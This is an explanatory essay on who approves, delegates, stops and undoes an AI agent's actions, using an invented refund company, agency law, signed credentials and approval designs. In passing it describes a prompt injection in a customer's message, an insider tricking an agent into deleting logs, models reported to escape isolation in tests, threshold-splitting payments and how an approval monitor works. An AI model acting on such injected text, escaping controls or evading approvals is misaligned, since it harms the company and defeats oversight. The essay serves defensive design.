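# Who approves, delegates, stops and undoes: decision authority when people work with AI agents

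## Which decisions must be allocated?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act (run code, send messages, move money) as well as answer questions. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Organisations have begun to give agents ordinary office work, most of which involves decisions that bind other people, such as whether to pay, whom to pay and when to stop. Authority is permission to make such a decision. For human staff, a job title and a spending limit settle most questions of authority in advance. An agent has neither until someone assigns them, so the organisation has to work out who has authority over each decision.

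The example throughout is an invented company that sells subscriptions and has overcharged some customers because of a pricing error. The company sets up an agent that reads the billing records, compares each charge with the price the customer agreed to, and issues refunds. A support manager sets the task. A finance controller is responsible for money leaving the company, and a system owner is responsible for the agent and everything it connects to. An on-call engineer watches the company's systems, including at night. A software vendor supplies the agent as a product and runs the model behind it. All figures for this company are illustrative.

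### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program that turns this text into action. The harness sends the model a request, carries out any actions specified in the reply, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is finished.

In the refund case, one round of this loop begins when the harness sends the model a billing record and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, a request in structured text to run the refund tool with a certain customer number and the amount €38. Joshi calls the reply "a request, not a decision", and no money has moved yet. The harness compares the call with its rules and then runs it, refuses it, or shows it to a person and waits. If the refund goes through, the payment system's confirmation returns to the model as more text, and the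 next round begins.

An organisation can require approval between an agent's request to use a tool and the tool's execution. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules, validation of the values in the call, and a wait for a person as steps that can happen at this point. The program that runs these checks should also handle stops, because a stop has to prevent both the next request to the model and the next tool run.

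*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which restrict what the agent does. The permission model sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that need approval and those that the harness prohibits. The sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. The two can fail independently, because an agent can pay an unauthorised refund without leaving its sandbox, and approval rules can't stop a process that has escaped the sandbox.

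Written instructions are weaker than either. Gertler and colleagues class them as context that the model takes in, without enforcement. An instruction forbidding refunds above €200 may well influence the model, but it doesn't guarantee compliance unless the harness also checks the amount.

### Eight decisions

The table sets out eight decisions that arise whenever an agent does an organisation's work, with one possible allocation for the refund company.

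| Decision | What its holder settles | Holder in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | What the agent should achieve, and for whom | Support manager: refund everyone whom the pricing error overcharged |
| Grant access | Which data, tools and accounts the agent can use | System owner: billing records to read, the refund tool to run |
| Approve an action | Whether a particular action may go ahead, before it happens | Finance controller, for any refund above €200 |
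| Accept the result | Whether the finished work is correct and complete | Support manager, after checking a sample against the billing records |
| Stop | Whether to halt the agent while it is running | On-call engineer, at any hour and without asking first |
| Undo | Whether to reverse what the agent did, and how far back | Finance controller, for money; the engineer then corrects the records |
| Restart | Whether a stopped agent may run again, and with what changes | System owner, once the cause is known |
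| Answer for the outcome | Who explains the result and bears the consequences | System owner |

Several of these decisions are distinct even though they look alike. Approval comes before a payment and acceptance comes after it. A batch of refunds can be wrong even if each refund was approved, for instance because the agent missed half the customers. Stopping the agent doesn't reverse the refunds it has already paid. Stopping and restarting also require different knowledge. An engineer can reasonably stop the agent on a suspicion, but whoever restarts it should know what went wrong.

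Other allocations would be defensible. A small firm might give one person five rows, though it would lose separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests or performs an action may not also approve it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues for setting out authority for each action, because a role name doesn't define it. For example, a "critic" in a team of research agents may detect a problem but have no authority to stop the work. The paper also distinguishes performing an activity from having the authority to accept its result. Its framework is conceptual and nobody has yet tested it in a working laboratory, but the point about role names seems right. It also applies to human titles such as "system owner", which don't define what someone may decide until someone fills in the rows.

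In a May 2026 post, which New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a shorter list. It told organisations to settle five questions before they connect an agent to real systems or data: who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who investigates incidents, and who can stop it. The questions about ownership (answering for the outcome), access and stopping match rows of the table. The other two cover activities, monitoring and incident review, that inform decisions to stop, undo or restart. Someone who monitors an agent but has no authority to make any of those decisions can only raise the alarm.

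The NCSC's five questions leave out who sets the task, who approves single actions, who accepts the work, who undoes it and who restarts the agent. The post condenses a longer document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote. The longer document does call for human approval of high-impact actions and for ways to reverse what an agent has done. Still, an organisation that answered only the five questions could stop a refund agent after 400 wrong payments and have no agreement on who may recover the money.

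### Authority, ability and accountability

Each row of the table involves three separate things. Authority is the permission to decide. Technical ability is the power to carry out the decision, or to act without one. Accountability is the duty to answer for what happened. When agents are involved, one party can easily have one of these without the others, though people tend to assume that the three go together, as they mostly do in a well-run office.

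The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a scenario in which an agent has the ability to act but not the authority. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to its computers' files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no right to order the deletion because they aren't in the privileged IT group. The agent deletes the logs anyway, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking. This scenario is invented, but Gertler and colleagues cite a related real event. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during internal tests of its models' cyber skills, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to others.

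People probably often have the authority to control an agent without the full ability to do so. A person who presses Stop, for example, is entitled to have everything stop. Joshi built a harness and assessed it against a 30-item checklist. Eleven items held, five went untested and 14 failed, including the one on stopping. In scripted tests, no new tool run or model request began after a stop, which was that item's core requirement, but an item fails if any tested part of it fails. One builder assessed one harness, with no second rater, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for agents in general. It does show that a Stop button can pass its main test without doing everything the person pressing it would expect.

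People can also be held accountable for decisions they did not make. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three domains, found that clinicians who used diagnostic software still made the final decision and were accountable for it. In another arrangement, the system made the decision that mattered and workers had to explain it to customers. The refund company would create the same problem if it let the agent reject claims and made support staff defend the rejections on the phone.

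The opposite failure is that no one can be held to account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that jointly approve payments, each doing a narrow part of the job. When a payment turns out wrong, fragmented logs and a long chain of small decisions make it hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error. Naming a person to answer for the outcome doesn't solve this, but it gives that person a reason to want better logs. In its post, the NCSC sensibly says that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised" to intervene. An on-call engineer who can stop the refund agent but expects a reprimand for every false alarm has the power to intervene without the incentive.

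### Formal and real authority

Someone can have the authority to decide and working controls, and still not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, who has real authority depends on who has the information.

A superior and a subordinate choose among projects that at first all look alike. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each of them pays for learning in time and effort. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree.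 She accepts, because choosing blind could go much worse. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her learning, her expected payoff is

*u* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*)

The subordinate's proposal settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, although the superior could have overruled him every time.

In the refund example, the finance controller is the superior and the refund agent is the subordinate. Suppose she has time to look properly into one large refund in ten (*E* = 0.1), the agent has a usable proposal in nine cases out of ten (*e* = 0.9), and α is 0.8. The agent's proposal then settles 81% of the cases. Her expected payoff is about 0.75*B* per refund, before subtracting the time and effort she spends checking. Looking into half of the refunds would raise it to 0.86*B*. If the extra time and effort are worth more to her than the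 difference of roughly 0.11*B*, she is right to keep approving most refunds unchecked. I find the model most useful for showing that rubber-stamping can happen without laziness or bad faith, when a busy person receives proposals from someone better informed.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and an agent that works fast and at volume creates both. Their model also assumes that the subordinate gains privately from his favourite project and works harder when he expects fewer vetoes, and there is no good reason to assume that of refund software. But their argument about information still applies, because it requires only that one party has read the records and the other hasn't. The practical consequence, according to Zheng and colleagues, is that an approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and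 the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the approver may be blamed for something she could not control. Whether approvers actually decide in practice is an empirical question.

A person can also have real authority that the organisation chart doesn't show. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that pre-approves discounts at a consumer goods company and is configured from the documented list of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks permission, but it cannot recognise the colleague everyone relies on for these decisions, because that colleague has no formal authority in the system. Filling in a table of decisions from job descriptions alone risks the same mistake.

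There is little research on these questions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to workplaces that use AI. It reports that only 14 of the 120 papers in a systematic review directly addressed who holds decision authority. The review focused on "human-centric" industry, so it may have missed work in other areas.

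### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control are less specific than any of this. The NCSC used them in interim advice that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* defines the terms. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they occur. With a human on the loop, people monitor the agent and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, the agent operates without human review.

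The labels describe how closely people follow a given kind of action, but not who those people are. "In the loop" applies to the refund company whether the finance controller approves large refunds or the support manager approves the ones he requested himself. "On the loop" means that somebody can intervene, but leaves open whether the engineer may halt the agent alone or must call the system owner first. None of the three labels specifies who grants access, accepts the work, restarts the agent or answers for it. One agent can also fit all three at once. For example, refunds above €200 wait for approval, smaller ones go out while the engineer watches, and nobody watches the nightly reading of billing records. The NCSC's interim advice goes further than the labels and recommends named individuals or groups for higher-risk uses.

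Somebody also has to set the €200 threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should determine when an action needs human approval. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as an action that itself needs an authorised holder. At the refund company, the finance controller would choose the threshold and the system owner would enter it. The vendor supplies the software that stores the threshold but has no row in the table. If an update resets the threshold to the vendor's default of €5,000, the finance controller formally keeps her authority, but refunds of €4,000 go out without her approval.

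## How is authority given to an agent, and can it be passed on?

The refund agent starts with no authority, so any authority it has must come from someone who already had it. People have long acted through others, as clients do through lawyers and companies do through directors. Courts have developed rules for when one person can act for another, known as the law of agency. These rules cover most of the problems that come up with AI agents, although several of the remedies don't work on software.

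### Actual and apparent authority

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) apply the law of agency to AI. Both draw mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a scholarly summary of American common law. Under the Restatement, agency begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

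An agent's actual authority covers the actions the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. This authority usually extends beyond the literal instruction. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the employer set no spending limit and a reasonable person in a hurry could have made the same choice.

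People who instruct AI agents leave the same gaps, and often larger ones. Kolt discusses an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment, which doesn't specify the platform, the kinds of transaction or the customers. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and might have to go back and ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. A legal test that depends on reasonable belief is also hard to apply to software, since researchers disagree about what it means for an AI agent to believe anything. If the refund company doesn't want its agent to add €10 to each refund as an apology, it would do better to specify the permitted amounts than to rely on the agent's reading of "refund everyone".

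Apparent authority exists when a principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. It can bind the principal to a deal that the principal privately told the agent not to make. Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects third parties because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones.

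Suppose the refund company puts its agent in the customer chat, and the agent promises someone €700 when its internal limit is €500. The payment system will block the payment, but the customer had no way of knowing about the limit and has a fair argument that the company owes the money. Air Canada's customer-service software promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer, and the airline was held liable, though for negligent misrepresentation and not under agency law. A company that limits what its agent can pay therefore needs a matching limit on what the agent can promise.

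### Subagents

Under the common law, an agent generally may not hand the work to someone else. Kolt sets out two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

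AI agents already create other agents. AutoGPT, an early and fairly crude example, could start additional agents to help with a task. Agents can also recruit people. Kolt cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to hire a crowd worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Kolt raises two questions that the common law doesn't fully answer: whether an AI agent should be entitled to appoint human subagents, and whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the person at the top.

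It does offer the refund company a sensible default. The agent shouldn't start helpers unless the support manager has agreed to it, and a long queue of refunds isn't an emergency. The manager can consent in advance by stating how many helpers the agent may start and what they may do. Consent in this form is easy to record, and nobody has to work out later what the agent reasonably believed.

### Why the remedies fail on software

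The Restatement reserves the role of agent for people, organisations and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software can't do either, and as Desai and Riedl point out, it can't consent to a relationship with a human. The bigger difficulty is that the law controls agents largely through the consequences they face. A human agent who exceeds her authority may lose her pay, owe damages or become personally bound by the contract she made. She may also become bound if she hides that she is acting for someone else, which gives her a reason to disclose it and gives the other side someone to hold to the deal. A program can't be bound by a contract or deterred by these penalties. Customers can still sue the company that runs it, but the threat of a lawsuit influences the company's managers and has no direct effect on the program.

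Kolt finds problems with each of the usual tools for controlling agents. Pay tied to performance doesn't motivate an agent that has no use for money. Developers might be able to build an agent that cares about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence, which penalties don't fix. Monitoring is useful but takes a lot of resources when an agent works faster than people can follow, and a second AI system that monitors the first can fail in similar ways.

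Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering to prevent them. They rely on the application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can request an action from another. Since a model acts only through its tools, these interfaces limit what it can do. In one of their examples, none of the controls depends on the agent fearing a penalty. A user asks an agent for the best phonograph under $500. The agent queries several shops' APIs, recommends one at $399 and waits for her approval. The shop's system then checks her card with her bank. The bank can alert her to any payment above $250, and she can contest the charge afterwards.

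This argument is good for controls on payment and on the form of a transaction, but weaker for controls on its purpose. A refund request with the right fields, a valid customer number and a permitted amount will go through even if the customer was never overcharged. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure, while Desai and Riedl think existing commerce supplies much of it. They agree that the limits can't depend on the agent's interest in obeying them. For the refund company, that means putting the limits in the payment system and the harness.

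### What passes along with a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. This is broader than splitting a job into parts, which doesn't settle who may decide what. The parties also need clear roles and boundaries, a shared understanding of the purpose, and some basis for trusting each other. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes how delegation should work, and its framework is meant to cover people and AI agents in either role.

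A helper that receives only a list of customer numbers and amounts has received a task in the narrow sense. To meet the fuller definition, the refund agent would also have to tell the helper the reason for the refunds, how much it may spend, which cases it must send back, and how someone will check its work. Without the reason, the helper will pay a customer on the list who joined after the pricing error ended, because it has no way to notice the problem.

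Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or too costly to check, the agent should divide the task further until each part can be checked. Under this rule, an agent could not delegate "Settle the complaints about pricing", but it could delegate "Pay each of these 200 customers the difference between the price charged and the price agreed", because anyone with the billing records can recalculate the amounts.

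Tomašev and colleagues also borrow an idea from the study of organisations, the zone of indifference, which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. This zone is wide for present AI systems, since they tend to comply unless a request triggers a safety rule. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding at the start can therefore reach C. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but looks odd in context. Deciding how often agents should do this is a hard design problem, because people who receive too many queries start approving them without reading them.

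When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, accountability follows the agreement between each pair. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable and B seeks compensation from C. B also has to verify C's work and send A a signed statement. A then checks both B's work and B's verification of C's.

Subcontracting between companies works roughly this way, and it makes sense when A, B and C belong to different companies with money to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegate put up a financial stake before it starts. But the refund agent and its helpers all belong to one company, so a claim by the agent against a helper would only move the company's own money around. It wouldn't deter the helper either, for the reasons Kolt gives. In that setting, the agreement that matters is the one with a person at the top.

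That person can't realistically audit every delegate in a long chain. The paper proposes a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human principal to renew its authority. An agent can take on liability only if a company with assets stands behind it, such as a vendor that has agreed to cover losses. Inside the refund company, the agent would have to halt and ask. The paper also calls for a tamper-proof log of who delegated what to whom, because without one nobody could establish where a chain went wrong.

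### From a shared login to a signed credential

To put these ideas into practice, a company first has to decide which account the agent will use. The quickest option is to give it the support manager's login. The payment system then can't distinguish the agent from the manager, and the log records the agent's payments as his. If the manager can refund up to €1,000 at a time, so can the agent, and it can also open every other system that accepts his password. To cut the agent off, the company has to change the password, which locks the manager out too.

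An agent with its own identity avoids all of this, but the identity has to belong to one particular running agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, observe that two agents built from the same release have identical model files, so a fingerprint of the model can't tell them apart. They instead give each agent a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a matching public one that anyone can look up. When the agent contacts a service, the service sends it a message to sign with its private key. The service then checks the signature against the public key, which confirms that the agent controls that identity and hasn't merely copied its name.

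Identity alone gives the agent no permission to act. Someone with authority has to grant permission separately, and can grant it narrowly. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting which operations an agent can perform as well as which tools or databases it can use, for instance by letting it read certain rows but change none. They accept standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they want access to begin when the task needs it and end with the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

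Suppose the support manager at the refund company may refund up to €1,000 at a time, and he delegates part of this authority on Monday morning. The figures are again illustrative.

| Term of the delegation | What the support manager grants |
|---|---|
| Who delegates | The support manager, under his own name |
| Who receives it | The refund agent, under its own identifier |
| Action | Refund an overcharge to the card that paid it |
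| Limit per refund | €500 |
| Limit per day | €20,000, for the agent and its helpers together |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 |
| Helpers | Two at most, which may not start others |

The manager can't delegate more authority than he has, so a limit of €1,500 per refund would be void even if he entered it. He also can't waive a check that is someone else's responsibility. The finance controller still approves every refund above €200, so the agent's €500 limit lets it propose refunds between €200 and €500 but not issue them without that approval.

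A signed credential puts these terms in a form that another computer can check. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, a trading agent's attributes include identifiers for the agent and for Alice, its owner; a maximum trade of $50,000; and a validity period from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Ramil and colleagues separate ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. A service that receives an order from this agent can verify the credential's signature, which no longer matches if someone has altered the $50,000 after signing. It can also confirm that the agent holds the right key and that the order is within the maximum and the dates.

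The credential in this example is valid but caps only the size of each trade, so an agent could make 100 trades at the maximum and move $5 million without breaking it. Ramil and colleagues list spending beyond an assigned budget among the threats they want to prevent, but enforcing a budget requires a running total, which a fixed credential doesn't contain. A signature also can't establish that the signer was entitled to delegate. If the support manager, whose own limit is €1,000, signed a credential for refunds of €5,000, the signature would still be valid, and the payment system would have to look up his limit to reject it.

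Expiry ends the permission on Friday even if everyone forgets. Revocation ends it early, but only if the withdrawal reaches the payment system. If the system checks a central list before every payment, revocation takes effect at once. If it accepts any credential with a valid signature and date, an agent whose permission the manager withdraws on Tuesday can go on paying until Friday. A common compromise is a credential that the agent must renew every few minutes, so a withdrawn permission soon runs out. Tomašev and colleagues propose that suspicious behaviour automatically trigger revocation all the way down the chain, because a helper with its own valid credential could otherwise carry on after the agent that started it has lost its credential. Even this may not be enough to stop an agent.

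### Two helpers and one budget

On Monday the refund agent starts two helpers and divides the customers between them by surname. The simplest way to equip them is to copy its own permission, which allows up to €500 per refund and €20,000 per day. Each helper then counts its own daily total from zero, so together they can pay out €40,000 in a day, twice what the manager delegated, while every payment passes every check. If the agent also keeps paying refunds itself, the total rises to €60,000. If each helper could start two more in the same way, the seven agents could pay out €140,000 a day.

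A rule that no helper may have more authority than the agent that started it doesn't prevent this, because each helper has exactly as much as that agent. Tomašev and colleagues require an agent to pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. They add that organisations should check the combined effect of many individual grants, which is the problem here.

The agent could divide the money and give each helper €10,000. Together they then can't exceed the total, but the division may not match the work. If one helper reaches its limit by noon and the other pays out only €3,000 all day, €7,000 goes unused while customers wait.

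A shared budget solves both problems. The payment system keeps one balance for the manager's delegation, and every payment by the agent or a helper reduces it. The system has to check the balance and subtract the payment in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Suppose that €300 is left and the helpers request payments of €180 and €170 at the same moment. If the system checks the balance for both requests before it subtracts either, it approves both and pays €350. With a single step, if the €180 payment goes first, €120 is left and the second helper has to wait. If a payment fails, the system puts the amount back.

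The payment system has to keep the balance, because a total based on the helpers' own reports is only as reliable as the least reliable helper. The system should also add up payments to the same customer before comparing them with the per-refund limit. Otherwise, a helper refunding a customer €380 could pay €190 twice and never reach the finance controller's €200 threshold. This could happen without any intent to evade her, because an agent that gets an error on a large payment may try smaller ones.

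### The confused deputy

All these limits assume that the agent uses its authority for the person who gave it. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks authority tricks it into using its own. Tomašev and colleagues trace the term to a 1988 paper by Hardy and describe the modern version as an agent with valid credentials that misuses them because of malicious people or hostile text. The Australian Signals Directorate's patching agent is a confused deputy because it deleted firewall logs for an insider who had no right to order the deletion.

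The refund agent is vulnerable because it reads text that customers write. A customer who paid the correct price might add a line to a support request saying that the support manager has approved a €190 refund. A language model receives the manager's instructions and the customer's message as text through the same channel, and may act on either. If it requests the refund, the payment system receives a genuine credential and an amount below the approval threshold, so it pays. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't prevent this, because the request really does come from the agent. The daily budget limits the damage, but 105 payments of €190 would fit within it.

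Narrower permissions help more. The payment tool could accept only customers on the list of overcharged accounts, calculate the largest refund from the billing records, and send money only to the card that paid. The false message might still mislead the model, but the tool would reject the request because permission depends on facts the customer can't supply in a chat. Where a task is too open-ended for such rules, Tomašev and colleagues rely on short-lived access and human approval instead.

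Helpers make the trick harder to notice. A helper has good reason to trust an instruction from the refund agent, even if the agent took it from a customer's message. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, so that no single delegate has enough information to object. The payment tool should therefore apply the same checks to a helper's request as to the agent's, however trustworthy the sender.

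### Whose permission counts in another company's service?

In the examples so far, the principal and the payment system belong to the same company. Agents also log in to shops, banks and booking sites, whose owners have their own views about who may use them. A user's permission determines what the agent may do on her behalf, but it doesn't obviously require the site's owner to let the agent in.

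Desai and Riedl argue that an agent can't complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation, because the seller decides which requests its systems will accept. They point to an earlier dispute over the food-delivery company Grubhub, which allegedly listed restaurants without their permission and caused late orders and complaints. On this view, the seller can in effect veto an agent's purchases by not offering an API, or by offering one that only certain agents may use.

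But some agents don't need such an API. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person does. A shop with a website for human customers has already built everything such an agent needs. The shop may be unable to refuse to cooperate, because it may not know an agent is there.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permissions extend to an agent acting for them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon objected that it had not authorised the agent and that Comet did not identify it as an agent. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as the user.

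Perplexity's argument has some force, since people have always been free to send someone else to the shops, and a site that can exclude agents can exclude those that compete with its own. But the law of agency gives it little support. That law determines when an agent's actions bind the principal, and a third party can normally refuse to deal with the agent. The shop also has a practical reason to want a choice, because it handles the returns and disputes when an agent buys the wrong thing.

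A service can choose to admit, restrict or refuse an agent that presents its own signed credential, but it loses that choice when the agent uses its owner's login. The refund company would face this problem if its agent had to issue refunds through a card processor's website. The support manager can authorise the payments, but he can't waive the processor's terms. If those terms prohibit automated access and the agent uses his login anyway, the processor might suspend the company's account, and then the human staff couldn't issue refunds either. The system owner should get the processor's agreement before connecting the agent.

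## Which actions need a person's approval, and does approval catch mistakes?

Once the card processor has agreed to admit the refund agent, the company has to decide which payments need a person's approval. Approval protects the company only if the approver would notice a wrong payment. Experiments from 2026 suggest that approvers often miss dangerous or faulty actions, although how often varies a lot with what they see.

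### Four forms of approval

The company could ask a person to approve each action, ask for approval once for a whole plan, write standing rules, or have a second AI model decide.

| Form | Who decides | What the decider sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | A person, every time | One tool call, often as a bare command | The action waits |
| Whole plan | A person, once, before work starts | The goal, limits and method, but not the individual calls | The plan stays a draft |
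| Standing rule | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance | A type of action, without the details of the case | Allowed actions run, forbidden ones don't, and those marked "ask" wait |
| Second model | A model that follows criteria from the vendor and the organisation | The proposed action and part of the conversation | The model decides without a person, unless it keeps refusing |

Asking about each action gives the approver the most opportunities to step in, but usually little information each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. Technical users can often judge such a command, but others typically can't. If the finance controller sees only a customer number and "€280", she can't tell whether the amount is right without the price charged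 and the price agreed. Some products let the approver do more than answer yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon Web Services' agent platform that hands an action back to a person, who can change its values or add information before it runs.

When nobody answers an approval request, the safe default is for the agent to wait, but a designer can let it proceed instead. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on video, and letting the video play on counted as approval, so someone who had left the room would have counted as approving every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. For payments, the refund company should treat silence as a refusal.

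When an agent submits a whole plan for approval, a person has to answer only once. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before a series of experiments begins, the operator sees a card listing the objective, the sample wells the agent may use, the number of injections it may make, and the method. Nothing runs until the operator clicks Approve. After that, the agent asks no more questions, and software checks every job against the approved limits. If the operator refuses, the plan stays a draft that the agent can revise.

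This works well for limits that a program can check. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single call. The finance controller might correctly approve a plan to pay each customer the difference between the price charged and the price agreed. If the agent then misplaces a decimal point and requests €380 instead of €38, the company still pays the wrong amount.

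A standing rule decides in advance whether a type of action needs approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its configuration file could alter its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Users can choose a stricter setting, in which the agent only proposes changes, or a looser one, in which it never asks.

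Rules depend on software recognising which actions they cover. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a model to read each tool's description and label its consequences, such as spending or deleting. On 100 unseen tools, the model's main label matched the human annotators' 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. The program refers low-confidence cases to the user, but a wrong label with high confidence can still trigger the wrong rule. Labelling is easier for the refund company, because its payment tool does only one thing.

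Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses a second model to approve actions in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The second model reviews most other actions, starting with a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower one reasons through it. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, because hostile instructions tend to enter through them.

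When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person. If the agent is running without a person to ask, the software ends the run. Anthropic wrote the second model's fixed instructions and its default lists of what to trust and what to block. The organisation can edit the lists, and the second model applies them to cases that neither Anthropic nor the organisation has seen.

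Products often combine these forms. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

The usual tests for whether an action needs approval are whether the organisation could reverse it, how much a mistake would cost, and whether it affects outsiders. Reading billing records passes all three easily. A refund is harder to reverse, because the company needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. The cost of a mistake depends on the size of the refund and the running total of refunds. Both the refund and any email about it also affect someone outside the company.

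*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that an agent should ask for approval when the next step is ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It allows low-risk navigation to be logged and checked afterwards. It recommends that an organisation explicitly choose a procedure for each of financial transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, though the procedures may differ.

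Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to take responsibility. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that the second part asks organisations to define significant checkpoints where the agent needs a person's approval. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations assessing the risks should consider how well the field tolerates errors, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, how far its actions extend and whether they're reversible, how much autonomy it has, and how complex the task is. For example, an agent that issues refunds has a fairly simple task, but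 its actions are hard to reverse.

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies call for a human checkpoint wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also say that requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed them. For everything else, they advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as the agents' agreement. Joint approval is less reliable if the agents all run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

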